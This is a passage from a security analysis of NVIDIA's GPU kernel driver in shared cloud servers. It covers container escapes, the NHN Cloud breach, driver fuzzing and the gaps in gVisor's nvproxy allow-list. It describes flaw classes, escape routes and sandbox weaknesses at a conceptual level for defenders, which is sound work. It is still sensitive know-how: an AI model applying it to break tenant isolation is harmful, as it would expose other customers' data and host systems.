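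NVIDIA fixed both flaws in October 2025. For the null pointer, it added a check that skips the steps requiring a GPU when the memory has no GPU associated with it. For the use after free, it wrote a new version of the record-creating function that keeps the record off the stack, but it seems to have used this version only in the function where Quarkslab triggered the problem. Quarkslab suspects that the other operations that keep their record on the stack are still vulnerable if someone finds another way to cause an oops partway through them, but it did not test this.

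If Quarkslab is right, a future null-pointer crash in the driver could be much worse than its severity score suggests. CVSS scores each flaw by itself, and someone scoring a new crash would have little reason to know that a record was on the stack at the time.

### An escape from a container on Azure

Quarkslab's exploit does not show whether anyone can attack the driver reliably from inside a container on a busy commercial service. Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025), of IBM's X-Force Offensive Research team, presented such an attack in *CUDA de Grâce*, a talk at the security conference Hexacon. They used a flaw they had found in NVIDIA's kernel driver to escape from their container on a live AI service in Microsoft's Azure cloud and take control of the host. These details come from an AI-written review of the talk, so they are less certain than Quarkslab's account of its own work.

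The flaw was a race condition that led to a double free. This can happen when two threads both check that an object still exists before either releases it, so both release it. The kernel's memory allocator may then give the same block to two owners. If one is an attacker, they can change data that the other relies on. A driver has to prevent this with locks, since a tenant can send it requests from many threads at once and retry until the timing works.

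The review does not give a CVE number, but the flaw is likely CVE-2025-23282, though this is not confirmed. That is the flaw NVIDIA described as a race condition but classified as a double free in its October 2025 bulletin, published the same month as the talk. NVIDIA credits Lovejoy and Palmiotti with CVE-2025-33219, but this is probably a different flaw. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026, about three months after the talk, and eSecurity Planet describes it as an integer overflow in the Linux kernel module, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside for it.

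If it is correct, the pair found at least two separate flaws in the Linux driver within a few months, and the six Linux flaws in the October bulletin include those that two teams used independently to take over a Linux kernel. An operator could not have known from the severity ratings alone that three of the six had working exploits.

The review places the attack on "multi-tenant serverless compute nodes" but does not name the Azure product. In a serverless service, the provider picks the machine that runs a customer's job, so the customer can't choose who else uses it. The review says the exploit makes attacks on other tenants possible, but does not describe Palmiotti and Lovejoy reading another customer's data.

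It is also unclear whether the "host" was a physical server or a virtual machine. A container's host is whatever machine runs the shared kernel, and in a large cloud this may be a virtual machine that the provider has set up to hold several containers. If the host was a virtual machine, Palmiotti and Lovejoy escaped the container and took over a guest kernel, but the hypervisor still separated them from the physical server. The other containers in the same virtual machine would still have been exposed.

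### The breach at NHN Cloud

On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud announced that an outsider had broken into its cloud service and installed malware. The intrusion was in its Gwangju region, which hosts South Korea's National AI Data Center. CNews' *Национальный ЦОД целой страны взломали хакеры благодаря кривым драйверам Nvidia* (2026) describes the centre as a protected, state-backed resource for training AI. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has operated since October 2023 and serves around 200 institutions and commercial clients. NHN Cloud had added NVIDIA's B300 GPUs there in August.

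Two English-language articles give most of the detail. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) summarizes a report by the security news site BleepingComputer. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) compares how two other outlets interpreted the company's notice and separates the details they confirmed from the unconfirmed ones.

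| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November, about 5:25 a.m. | The first intrusion attempt that NHN Cloud has identified | Faisal |
| 4 December | A flood of traffic disrupts another NHN region, Pyeongchon | ThreatRoundup |
| 5 December | NHN Cloud confirms the breach | KBY Technologies |
| 6 December | NHN Cloud publishes its notice | ThreatRoundup |
| 7 December, 9 a.m. | NHN Cloud restores access to its programming interface in all regions | ThreatRoundup |

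NHN Cloud has not linked the flood of traffic to the breach. It is still working out when the attacker first succeeded, since 29 November is only the date of the first known attempt.

The reports agree on the main points. NHN Cloud says the attacker used a weakness in NVIDIA GPU drivers to get into containers. It found malware on hypervisors, and records showed that some customers' virtual machines there had communicated with outside addresses. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data. Faisal adds that NHN Cloud said the content of services on those virtual machines had been exposed, but the other reports mention only the traffic. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026) reports that NHN Cloud is notifying affected customers individually about the risk of a leak.

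All of this comes from NHN Cloud, which has some reason to blame a supplier, and nobody outside the company has published evidence that the driver was involved. But the company has reported the breach to the Korea Internet and Security Agency, so a false explanation would be risky.

### Which flaw was it, and was there a patch?

NHN Cloud has not published a CVE number or a driver version, and Antipov (2026), in *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи*, reported on 8 December that the company had still not named the flaws. The number of flaws is also uncertain, since ThreatRoundup describes several and Faisal describes one.

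KBY Technologies reports that NHN Cloud applied security patches after the breach, but the company did not say which ones or for what software. ThreatRoundup lists five serious flaws from NVIDIA's 30 September bulletin and notes that nobody knows whether the attacker used any of them. NVIDIA rated dozens of other flaws in the same bulletin as high severity. If the attacker used a flaw from the bulletin, NVIDIA had announced it two months before the first known attempt.

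The attacker may instead have used something newer, such as NvRoot or ForgePtr. NVIDIA published CVE-2026-65152 one day after NHN Cloud's notice, which suggests a link, but NHN Cloud had already reported applying its patches by then. Those patches were for something else unless NHN Cloud received the fixed driver early. The attacker may also have used a flaw that NVIDIA didn't know about at the time and that still has no CVE.

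Even if a patch existed and NHN Cloud had installed it, the servers might have remained vulnerable. Schock points out that an updated driver takes effect only after someone reloads the kernel module or restarts the machine. Doing either means stopping every program using the GPU.

### How did the attacker get from a container to the hypervisors?

An attacker normally has to be running code on a machine already to reach its driver, so a driver flaw is an odd way to get into a container. The attacker in the NHN Cloud incident could have rented a GPU container, stolen a customer's login or broken into a customer's application. 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026) reports that the attacker reached an "internal" container environment. This could mean they started in one container and used the driver to reach others, or containers that NHN Cloud runs for its own purposes.

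The reports differ on the next step, the attack on the hypervisor. The same article presents it as a continuation of the attack on the containers. 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, which relays Chinese state television, leaves out the containers and says the attackers used the driver flaws to break into the hypervisor. KBY Technologies, more cautiously, notes that the company has not explained how the attacker moved from the containers to the hypervisor, and that one of the outlets KBY compared found no confirmation that the attacker had crossed any isolation boundary.

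The answer depends on how NHN Cloud had arranged its machines and shared its GPUs, and it has not published either. There are at least three possibilities:

| Where the container ran | What a driver flaw alone would give the attacker | What else they would need to control a hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| On a physical machine whose kernel also ran virtual machines | Control of that machine and its hypervisor | Nothing |
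| On a physical machine used only for containers | Control of that machine | A way across the network, such as stolen credentials |
| In a virtual machine with its own NVIDIA driver | Control of the guest kernel | Stolen credentials, or a flaw in the hypervisor or in the host's GPU software |

NHN Cloud's response suggests that credentials played a part in the attack. ThreatRoundup reports that the company disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges it believed had leaked. Faisal describes it as an operations management tool. Cloud companies use such tools to control many machines at once, so an attacker who took over the tool could have reached the hypervisors without exploiting another technical flaw. It would also have been a quick way to spread the malware, which Faisal and KBY Technologies say was on more than one hypervisor.

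But the attacker could also have taken over a hypervisor first and found the credentials there. If the driver flaw led straight to the hypervisor, a barrier above the driver failed. If the attacker escaped from a virtual machine that had its own driver, a barrier below the driver also failed, or the attacker bypassed it through the management tool. The breach isn't evidence for or against virtual machines until NHN Cloud explains the route.

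### Have attackers done this before?

These cases show that a flaw in the kernel driver can be enough to escape a container. Quarkslab published how an ordinary process can gain full control of the kernel, in enough detail for others to check, and Palmiotti and Lovejoy gained the same control from inside a container on a commercial service. No case clearly shows a driver flaw breaking a virtual machine's isolation, and neither does GPUBreach, an attack that starts in GPU memory. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that GPUBreach takes under 20 seconds on a workstation card.

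The attack that NHN Cloud reported on its own systems appears to be the first documented case of criminals or spies using an NVIDIA driver flaw, even though anyone could download an exploit for the driver in 2012. Attackers may have had little reason to use one for most of the years since. NVIDIA GPUs were mostly in personal computers, where an attacker who can already run a program has easier ways to become root. Shared GPU servers that hold valuable models and data are much more recent.

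However, the lack of earlier reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Few operators record the individual requests that tenants send to the driver, and an attacker who controls the kernel can erase the logs that do exist. NHN Cloud found malware and unexpected network traffic, both from what the attacker did after getting in. An attacker who copied another tenant's data through their own container's normal connection might have left neither.

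## What did publishing the source code in 2022 change?

Quarkslab and the IBM researchers attacked a driver whose source code anyone can read. Before 2022, outsiders had only the compiled machine code and had to work out what it did before they could look for flaws. Publishing the source has helped both those who want to fix the driver and those who want to attack it. But NVIDIA had already begun moving some of the driver's work into the GSP's firmware, which is still closed.

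### From an option to the default

In May 2022, NVIDIA published the source of its Linux kernel modules with version 515 of the driver. Users can choose either the GPL, which the Linux kernel uses, or the more permissive MIT licence. The code supported only Turing and Ampere GPUs, so older ones still needed the closed build. NVIDIA considered the open modules ready for production use in data centres but only alpha quality on GeForce and workstation cards.

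Two years later, NVIDIA announced that the open modules would become the default from version 560, since applications now ran at least as fast with them. On the newest GPUs there is no longer a choice:

| GPU generation | Kernel modules that work |
|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta | Closed only |
| Turing, Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper | Either, but NVIDIA recommends open |
| Grace Hopper, Blackwell and later | Open only |

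The 580 driver series is also the last to support GPUs that need the closed build. Arch Linux replaced its main NVIDIA packages with the open modules at version 590, as its *NVIDIA 590 driver drops Pascal and lower support* explains. Hosts that share a GPU among virtual machines may switch later, because NVIDIA recommended the open modules for virtualization only on Ada Lovelace or later GPUs in its *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule*.

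NHN Cloud's B300s are Blackwell GPUs, which need the open kernel modules, but the company has not said which GPUs the attacker reached.

NVIDIA still develops the driver in private. It keeps one codebase for several operating systems and publishes a snapshot of the Linux part with each release. Outsiders can propose changes, and NVIDIA may include them in a later version. In 2022 it said the code didn't follow the Linux kernel's design conventions and was not a candidate for inclusion in the kernel.

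### What is still closed

People often still call this software NVIDIA's "proprietary driver". That is now only partly accurate, because the driver has three main parts and NVIDIA has published one of them:

| Part | Where it runs | Source | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA libraries and user-space driver | The tenant's own process | Closed | Mainly the tenant's own program |
| Kernel modules | The kernel | Open | The whole kernel and everything it controls |
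| GSP firmware | A processor on the GPU | Closed | The GPU, including other tenants' data on it |

heise online's *Nvidia prefers open source Linux kernel drivers from now on* notes that the closed parts must have the same version number as the kernel modules. An operator therefore can't keep an old, well-studied kernel module and update only the CUDA libraries.

The closed libraries matter little to the host's security because a hostile tenant can bypass them, but the firmware matters much more. NVIDIA says the 2022 release was possible because it had moved work to the GSP, a design it introduced over the previous year. The open modules depend on the GSP, so they can't support GPUs older than Turing. The closed build can still run some GPUs with the GSP turned off, and the CPU then does that work inside the kernel.

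No public figure seems to exist for how much of the driver's logic has moved into the firmware. NVIDIA said in 2022 that nouveau, an older community-written driver, could gain clock and thermal management by using the same firmware, so the firmware handles at least those two tasks. It may also handle some of the nine control commands that gVisor's developers couldn't find in the published source, if the open modules pass them on to the GSP.

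### What could a firmware flaw reach?

The GSP firmware is *trusted code*, meaning that the system's security depends on it whether or not anyone has checked it. Tenants can reach it indirectly, because some of their requests to nvidia.ko make the driver send the GSP a message that may contain values they chose. The firmware is therefore part of the residual attack surface. Operators can't fix it themselves, since the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

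*Moneta* (Jung, Jang et al., 2025) compares the damage from attacks on different layers. An attacker who takes over the user-space driver has limited effects on the rest of the system, while one who takes over the kernel driver controls the kernel. Taking over the GPU falls in between, because it breaks the isolation between programs on the GPU but doesn't directly give control of the CPU.

An attacker who controls the firmware still has two possible routes to the host. The GPU can read and write main memory without involving the CPU, so the attacker could try to change the kernel's data. An *IOMMU*, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, can block much of this. The firmware can also send the kernel driver a malformed reply. If the driver uses a length or an address from that reply without checking it, the attacker may be able to compromise the kernel.

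Moving code from the kernel to the GSP therefore makes a mistake in that code less dangerous to the host but hides it from outside researchers. This may be a good trade for an operator who gives each tenant a whole GPU. It does less for tenants who share a GPU, because a mistake in either place puts their data at risk.

### Who gains from readable source?

In its 2022 announcement, NVIDIA said reviews from Linux users would improve the driver's security. Anyone, including attackers, can now read the code. Outsiders can audit it, test it with better tools and build a corrected version without waiting for NVIDIA.

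The header files can help both attackers and defenders. They define the layout of the data structures that programs send to the driver. Quarkslab used them to make requests without CUDA's libraries, which made it practical to look for flaws by hand. Developers of a request filter, such as gVisor's, need the same definitions to tell a valid request from an invalid one.

Yan and colleagues needed the source to build a modified driver that captured CUDA's commands. Each time CUDA wrote to the doorbell register, the driver translated addresses through the GPU's page tables to find the commands in memory. Reading the doorbell always returned zero, so they had CUDA write to an ordinary page of memory instead and passed each value on to the real register.

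CUDA's closed-source library still worked with the modified driver. An operator could in principle use the same method to watch what a tenant runs, but every submission would then have to go through the kernel.

Yan and colleagues list research that followed the 2022 release, including a method for detecting malicious GPU activity from the driver's records and an attack that leaks information between the hardware partitions that NVIDIA's MIG feature creates on a GPU.

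The published source helps attackers most when NVIDIA fixes a flaw. NVIDIA's bulletins rarely name the faulty request, but anyone can look for it by comparing the source before and after the fix. Each source release mixes many unrelated changes, so this takes work, though much less than comparing machine code. Operators can then check whether their sandbox blocks the request, while attackers can target anyone who hasn't updated yet.

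Keeping the source closed had not stopped the anonymous researcher in 2012 or Chang in 2017 from finding serious flaws. Nor had it stopped the developers of GraphicsFuzz, a tool that tests graphics drivers with *shaders*, small programs that run on the GPU. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the tool led NVIDIA to fix CVE-2017-6259, a flaw in its Linux driver that could freeze the whole machine.

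### What has fuzzing found?

*Fuzzing* means sending a program many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. It works much better on a driver when researchers have the source code, because they can compile the driver with two aids. Coverage tracking records which code each input reaches, so the fuzzer can build on inputs that reach new code. A memory checker reports an invalid access as soon as it happens, even if it wouldn't have crashed the machine. Two research teams have fuzzed the open modules this way.

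Many requests to the driver must identify existing objects by number, and a random number almost never matches one. Jung and colleagues therefore ran real graphics and computing programs on a GPU in a virtual machine and saved snapshots of the whole virtual machine, including the driver's objects. They ran 128 fuzzers in parallel from these snapshots for 24 hours on a server, with software imitating the GPU's responses. On average, the fuzzers reached about 17,100 blocks of the driver's code, compared with 7,600 without the snapshots.

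They found five flaws in version 530, four of which they could find only with the snapshots. The two most serious, which share the number CVE-2024-0090, are out-of-bounds writes. In both, a size calculation overflows, so the driver reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. The fuzzer found one of these by starting from a snapshot taken after a program had made 9,441 system calls, a state that random requests would be unlikely to reach.

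The other write was in code for graphics memory. The request that triggered it appeared hundreds of times in recordings of the graphics program, but at most once in those of the computing program. A sandbox for tenants who only run computations might be able to block the request, if CUDA works without that one call.

*StepStone* (Zou, Pu and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed the driver through NVIDIA's own libraries. It used a language model to turn the documentation for the CUDA, Vulkan and OpenCL programming interfaces into descriptions of each function that a fuzzer could use. The fuzzer called the functions, and the libraries turned these calls into valid requests to the driver. In seven days of testing on driver version 560, it found 11 previously unknown flaws, some of which have since received CVE numbers.

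In one of the flaws, the driver released a block of memory but kept a pointer to it in the description attached to an opened device file. When a program called mmap on that file, the driver followed the old pointer. Judging by the function names, at least three of the other flaws are in UVM, which every CUDA tenant needs.

Runs of the same length found nothing new in AMD's driver or in the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. But Zou and colleagues don't present this as a ranking of the companies. They tested NVIDIA's driver on a server with eight GPUs and AMD's on a machine with one. NVIDIA's driver also has about 1.25 million lines of code, five times as many as AMD's.

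The descriptions cost about $1,200 in model fees, and the researchers estimate that newer models could produce them for about $200, which almost any attacker could afford. However, NVIDIA's libraries normally send well-formed requests, so the fuzzer is less likely to find mistakes in how the driver handles malformed ones, which a hostile tenant can send.

The source was more useful for detecting failures than for working out which inputs to send the driver. Zou and colleagues also tried KernelGPT, which uses a language model to write fuzzing descriptions from a driver's source. On NVIDIA's driver, it missed more than 60 data structures and type definitions, and they judged the result unusable. Newer language models may well do better.

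### Why CVE counts can't settle the argument

The number of CVEs fell in 2023 and 2024 and jumped in September 2026, but neither change shows whether publication made the driver safer.

A CVE records when someone reported a flaw, not when a programmer introduced it. The open and closed builds share most of their code, so a flaw that a researcher finds in the open source may have been in the closed driver for years. Reporting the flaw raises the CVE count even though fixing it makes the driver safer. A low count doesn't show that the driver is safe either, because attackers don't report the flaws they keep for themselves. Researchers would probably have found more flaws even in a closed driver, because they now have AI tools and GPU servers have become more valuable.

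The fuzzing results don't show a trend either. Jung and colleagues found five flaws in version 530 and Zou and colleagues found 11 in version 560, but they used different methods and hardware. A better test would run one fuzzer for the same length of time on every release since 2022 and check when each flaw first appeared. The published snapshots make this possible, at least for the kernel modules.

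On balance, publishing the source has probably helped operators who install fixes quickly. Skilled attackers could already find flaws in the closed driver, but the best tools for finding them in bulk need the source. Operators who update only a few times a year benefit less and are exposed to more of the risk.

### Would a driver written in Rust be safer?

The programming language Rust is designed to rule out most memory errors, which are slow to find one at a time. Nova, a new driver for NVIDIA GPUs, is written in Rust and developed inside the Linux kernel project, where other kernel developers can review each change in public. NVIDIA engineers are among the main contributors, but according to *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2*, the company had not yet officially said what role it plans for the driver.

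The Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* describes two drivers, nova-core and nova-drm, that are meant to replace nouveau on GPUs with a GSP (Turing and later). Nova-core communicates with the hardware and the GSP firmware, and nova-drm builds on it to serve ordinary programs.

Nova cannot yet replace NVIDIA's modules. Support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs was still being added for Linux 7.2, and Danilo Krummrich, one of the lead developers, accepted the changes that let nova-drm call nova-core only in June 2026. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support* reports further work on starting the GSP and handling its firmware. *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that part of the code for sharing a GPU among virtual machines will go into Linux 7.5, and the rest into 7.6 at the earliest. CUDA was among the topics at the Linux Plumbers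 Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop*, but there is no sign yet that Nova can run CUDA programs for tenants.

Another Rust driver can already do so on some hardware. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) covers nvdriver, an independent replacement for NVIDIA's kernel driver. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026) reports that nvdriver's developer used Anthropic's Claude to reverse-engineer the NVIDIA driver's calls, and that nvdriver still needs NVIDIA's header files and user-space libraries. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?* found that it had been verified only on V100 cards, which date from 2017. nvdriver was first released on 29 November 2026, so it is too new to trust with hostile tenants.

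The flaws from the two fuzzing projects give a rough idea of what Rust could prevent:

| Type of flaw | Jung and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Effect of safe Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use after free | 0 | 4 | Prevents it |
| Null pointer | 2 | 1 | Prevents it |
| Out-of-bounds access | 3 | 1 | Blocks the access, but may crash the kernel |
| Other invalid address | 0 | 2 | Probably prevents it |
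| Failed internal check | 0 | 3 | Little or none |

Rust's compiler rejects code that could use memory after freeing it, and it makes programmers handle null pointers. Out-of-bounds accesses are harder to rule out in advance, so the program checks for many of them as it runs. A failed check can stop the kernel, so a tenant might still be able to crash the machine but not take it over. These guarantees apply only to safe Rust. A driver also needs some code marked "unsafe", for example to access hardware, and the programmer has to ensure memory safety there.

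By this count, Rust would have prevented or contained 13 of the 16 flaws. The share for the whole driver is probably lower, because both teams used tools that are designed to detect memory errors and miss the driver's recurring permission flaws. Rust doesn't prevent permission flaws, and its compiler can't check whether the driver has put the right address in a GPU page table. A wrong entry could give one tenant access to another's memory even in a fully memory-safe driver.

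Nova also relies on the same closed firmware as NVIDIA's own modules, and its Rust code has to interpret the firmware's messages. In February 2026, Alexandre Courbot of NVIDIA proposed that Nova log a warning whenever it finished processing a message with data left over, since this usually indicates a bug. Such a warning helps developers find accidental errors, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the GSP from sending messages of the expected length with false contents.

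## How much does a sandbox above the driver remove?

Tenants who need CUDA still depend on NVIDIA's own kernel modules, so an operator has to limit what tenants can send to the driver. An ordinary container barely does this. gVisor, a user-space kernel, intercepts each request and decides whether to forward it. This blocks most of a tenant's routes into the rest of the Linux kernel and some of the routes into the driver, but gVisor still has to forward the requests that CUDA needs.

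### What still reaches the host kernel

In an ordinary container, the main limit on system calls is the Linux filter *seccomp* (secure computing). The default seccomp profile in Docker, a widely used container platform, blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls, and Docker calls it "moderately protective". The blocked calls include those that load kernel modules, mount file systems and reboot the machine. Docker's list of blocked calls doesn't include ioctl, which every CUDA program needs to run.

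In gVisor, a process called the *Sentry* takes the place of the kernel. gVisor's introduction for security researchers gives two examples of how it handles system calls. When a program requests its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without calling the host. When a program waits for data from another program through a pipe, the Sentry manages the pipe but may make a host call to suspend one of its threads. A strict seccomp filter limits which host calls the Sentry can make. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, calls this filter the second layer of defence.

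CVE-2026-31431 is a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic interface, which programs reach through a special type of socket. Docker's profile now blocks that type of socket because of the flaw. Under gVisor, the Sentry handles socket requests, so a tenant would not normally have reached the kernel's cryptographic code even before the flaw was known.

GPU support is an exception to this design. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry doesn't implement or pass through specialized interfaces such as device-specific ioctls. But CUDA needs them, so gVisor relays GPU operations to the host's kernel drivers, as gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* explains.

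The exception also weakens the second layer. Perot lists GPU support among the features that need a looser filter. The Sentry normally can't open new files on the host, but the 2023 design for GPU support has to let it open the GPU's device files. Code from July 2025 has an option that, judging by its name, lets a more trusted helper process open them instead.

| What the tenant does | Ordinary container | gVisor with a GPU |
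|---|---|---|
| Makes an ordinary system call | The host kernel handles it, unless a filter blocks it | The Sentry handles it, with a limited set of host calls |
| Sends the driver an ioctl | The host driver handles it | The Sentry forwards it if it is on a list |
| Uses memory mapped from the driver | Direct access | Direct access |
| Sends commands to the GPU | Direct access | Direct access |

### Why a seccomp filter can't read a driver request

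A seccomp filter is a small program that Linux runs when a process makes a system call. Perot explains that its entire input is 64 bytes: the system call number, the processor type, the address of the instruction that made the call, and six arguments. The filter returns a decision, such as to allow the call, reject it or kill the process.

An ioctl's arguments are a file descriptor, a request number and usually a pointer. The filter can check the request number against a list, but it receives the pointer only as an address and can't read the structure stored there.

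This limit is deliberate. The kernel's documentation, *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, says that filters cannot follow pointers because doing so would expose them to *time-of-check to time-of-use* attacks. If a filter could read the structure, a tenant could send a harmless one, wait for the filter to approve it, and change it from another thread before the driver read it, so the driver would act on a request the filter had never checked.

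The limit matters a great deal for NVIDIA's driver because so many operations share a request number. A filter that lets CUDA run has to allow the ioctl for control commands and the ioctl for creating objects. Allowing these also allows every command and class that the driver will accept from the caller.

The Sentry's own filter also can't tell one control command from another. gVisor's design document says this limits how well the filter can protect the host from a compromised Sentry. An attacker who took over the Sentry could send the driver any control command through the one ioctl that the filter must allow.

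### How gVisor forwards a request

gVisor handles NVIDIA GPUs through *nvproxy*, which checks the host's driver version before the tenant's program starts. gVisor's *nvproxy.go* (2023) refuses any version that isn't on its list, because NVIDIA doesn't promise to keep the layout of the structures in the driver's interface the same between releases. A layout that is right for one version may put values in the wrong place for another.

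If a program then asks for the GPU's name, for example, the request goes through these steps:

1. **Intercept.** The program calls ioctl on what looks like /dev/nvidiactl. This file belongs to gVisor, which has opened a separate real device file on the host to match it. The Sentry receives the call.
2. **Recognize.** The Sentry looks up the ioctl number in the list for this exact driver version. Since this ioctl carries control commands, it also reads the command number from the structure and looks that up. If the number is missing from the list, the program gets an error and the driver receives nothing.
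3. **Copy and translate.** The Sentry copies the structure into its own memory, along with any other structures it points to. It replaces the tenant's pointers with the addresses of the copies.
4. **Forward.** The Sentry sends a new ioctl to the host driver, with the copied structure.
5. **Return.** The driver writes the GPU's name into the copy. The Sentry copies the result to the tenant's memory, and the program continues.

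The Sentry can read the structure safely because it copies it first. The tenant can still change the original, but the driver reads only the copy. This should also protect the driver from some of its own bugs. If the driver reads a length twice and assumes it hasn't changed, a tenant in an ordinary container might change it between reads, but a gVisor tenant can't do this to a copied structure.

Copying doesn't work when a program shares its own memory with the GPU, because both must access the same physical pages. gVisor is designed to pin the tenant's pages and temporarily map them into the Sentry. The Sentry gives the driver the temporary address and removes the mapping once the ioctl returns, but keeps the pages pinned until the tenant frees the corresponding object.

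Unified memory leaves gVisor with even less control. The Sentry can't intercept GPU page faults, so gVisor maps UVM's device file directly into the tenant's program, as in an ordinary container. The tenant can then cause page migrations by touching memory, and nvproxy's list has no effect on them.

### What is on the list?

gVisor's *package nvproxy* describes four lists for each driver version: ioctls to the main device files, ioctls to UVM, control commands and object classes. Together they form an *allow-list*, which means that gVisor refuses anything not on it. The developers didn't have to add this as a separate security feature. nvproxy can't copy a structure until someone has written code for its layout, so it supports only the requests that someone has implemented.

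nvproxy's developers began with the commands that real programs use. The minimal CUDA program they recorded in 2023 sent 55 different control commands. By April 2026, nvproxy had code for 183. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but supporting more programs, GPUs and driver versions clearly takes many more commands than a minimal program needs.

The list of allowed commands also grows when users report failures. A 2024 GitHub bug report, *nvproxy*, describes a program that failed because gVisor didn't recognize a control command. A developer couldn't reproduce the failure on an A100 in Google's cloud, and suspected that the cause was a different driver version or something specific to Oracle's cloud. Testing on a single machine therefore can't reveal every command that customers need. Removing commands is harder than adding them because, as gVisor's design document warned in 2023,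 restrictions introduced after launch could break existing users' programs.

Operators can narrow the list with *driver capabilities*, NVIDIA's names for groups of features such as compute, graphics and video. According to NVIDIA's *Specialized Configurations with Docker*, these settings control which driver libraries and programs the toolkit puts inside a container. In an ordinary container, this isn't a security barrier, because a tenant can bring a missing library or build the requests by hand, and the driver will still process them.

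gVisor also uses the capabilities to decide which requests it will forward and to build the Sentry's seccomp filter. Leaving out graphics therefore does more in gVisor than in an ordinary container. It might, for example, block the graphics-memory flaw that Jung and colleagues found.

### What gVisor leaves to the driver and hardware

gVisor's 2023 design explicitly does not aim to add isolation between GPU programs beyond what the driver and hardware already provide. *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (Perot, 2023) explains that this is because using a GPU means running code on it, where the driver and hardware enforce isolation. gVisor therefore can't compensate for a wrong entry in the driver's page tables.

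*GKE Sandbox*, Google Cloud's documentation for a commercial service based on gVisor, tells customers not to use GPU time-sharing in sandboxed workloads because the GPU doesn't fully isolate those workloads. In time-sharing, several tenants take turns on one GPU. In the 2023 design, gVisor's developers also weren't sure it was safe to give sandboxed containers access to NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs run on a GPU at once. NVIDIA says the service protects each program's memory but doesn't isolate errors.

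nvproxy's non-goal concerns tenants who share a GPU. The design treats the driver's attack surface separately, and the developers expected that supporting only computing would let them narrow the set of requests that reach the driver. An operator who gives each tenant a whole GPU loses little from the non-goal and still benefits from the smaller set of requests.

### Requests that gVisor forwarded without reading

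nvproxy's allow-list had at least two gaps. In April 2026, ibondarenko1, in *nvproxy*, proposed a change on GitHub to close them. gVisor had specific code for 183 control commands, but it also forwarded two kinds that it couldn't interpret: older commands for the GSP, and commands for an object class called NV2081_BINAPI. For these, it copied up to 1 MB of data from the tenant and passed it to the host driver without checking what was in it.

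The gaps existed because NVIDIA hasn't documented these commands, so gVisor's developers couldn't write code to interpret their data. They could either forward the data unread or reject the commands, which risked breaking programs because at least some versions of NVIDIA's own libraries needed them. ibondarenko1 wanted gVisor to reject them, and pointed out that gVisor's equivalent for Google's TPU chips already rejects unknown commands.

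The gVisor collaborator ayushr2 agreed with the direction but wasn't sure CUDA programs would keep working. Libraries for the 525 driver series still used the NV2081_BINAPI commands. Most customers of Google's service had since moved to version 580 or later, which might not need them, but ayushr2 hadn't tested this. The minimal CUDA program from 2023 didn't create an object of this class, so simple programs may be unaffected.

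ibondarenko1 also suggested that gVisor could allow individual commands later, with proper checks, if someone turned out to need them. ayushr2 replied that this wasn't possible for undocumented commands. Here the closed parts of NVIDIA's software limit what an open-source sandbox can do. The developers can copy the layouts in NVIDIA's published kernel modules, but not those of an interface that NVIDIA has kept to itself.

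The proposal was still open on 11 April 2026. gVisor may have merged it since, which an operator can check in the source of the release they run.

Closing the gaps would prevent a tenant from sending arbitrary data to the GSP through these two routes, but would not affect the other 183 commands. ibondarenko1 writes that gVisor validates the parameters of those commands, which may suggest closer checking than takes place. gVisor can handle a structure that contains no pointers just by copying the right number of bytes, and a structure with the correct layout can still contain a value that the driver mishandles.

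### How new features widen the list

Four days after that proposal, another contributor asked for gVisor to accept more requests. *Adds device, ioctls, and new CapProfiling capability* (luiscape, 2026) was meant to support Nsight, NVIDIA's tools for measuring how a program uses the GPU. Developers have good reason to want this, since GPU time is expensive and the measurements show where a program wastes it.

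The profiling tools need object classes and control commands that nvproxy didn't support. One command carries a list of operations on the GPU's registers. According to luiscape, gVisor copies the list into the Sentry, corrects the pointer to it and forwards it to the driver. The driver then has to decide which registers the tenant may use, so an operator who turns on profiling relies on another permission check inside the driver.

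Profiling also creates a risk unrelated to memory errors, because detailed measurements of a shared GPU can reveal what another tenant is doing on it (a *side channel*). luiscape therefore proposed a separate profiling capability that is off by default. Even an operator who allows "all" capabilities would have to add profiling by name.

During review, luiscape removed an extra device file, /dev/nvidia-uvm-tools, from the change after ayushr2's comments, because the tools didn't strictly need it. gVisor's automated tests stopped the first attempt to merge the change because the change named a parameter structure that didn't exist in NVIDIA's driver. On 25 April 2026 the proposal was still open with this error, and it isn't clear whether gVisor adopted it later.

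This is probably close to the best way to add a risky feature, because tenants who don't profile their programs lose nothing. But the capability allows every command in the group, so a customer who turns it on to use one Nsight tool also gets the commands for the others.

### What would Quarkslab's exploit lose inside gVisor?

Quarkslab ran its exploit outside any sandbox, so gVisor's effect on it has to be inferred from how the exploit and gVisor work. The published version needed the webcam's buffers, and even an ordinary container can block access to those.

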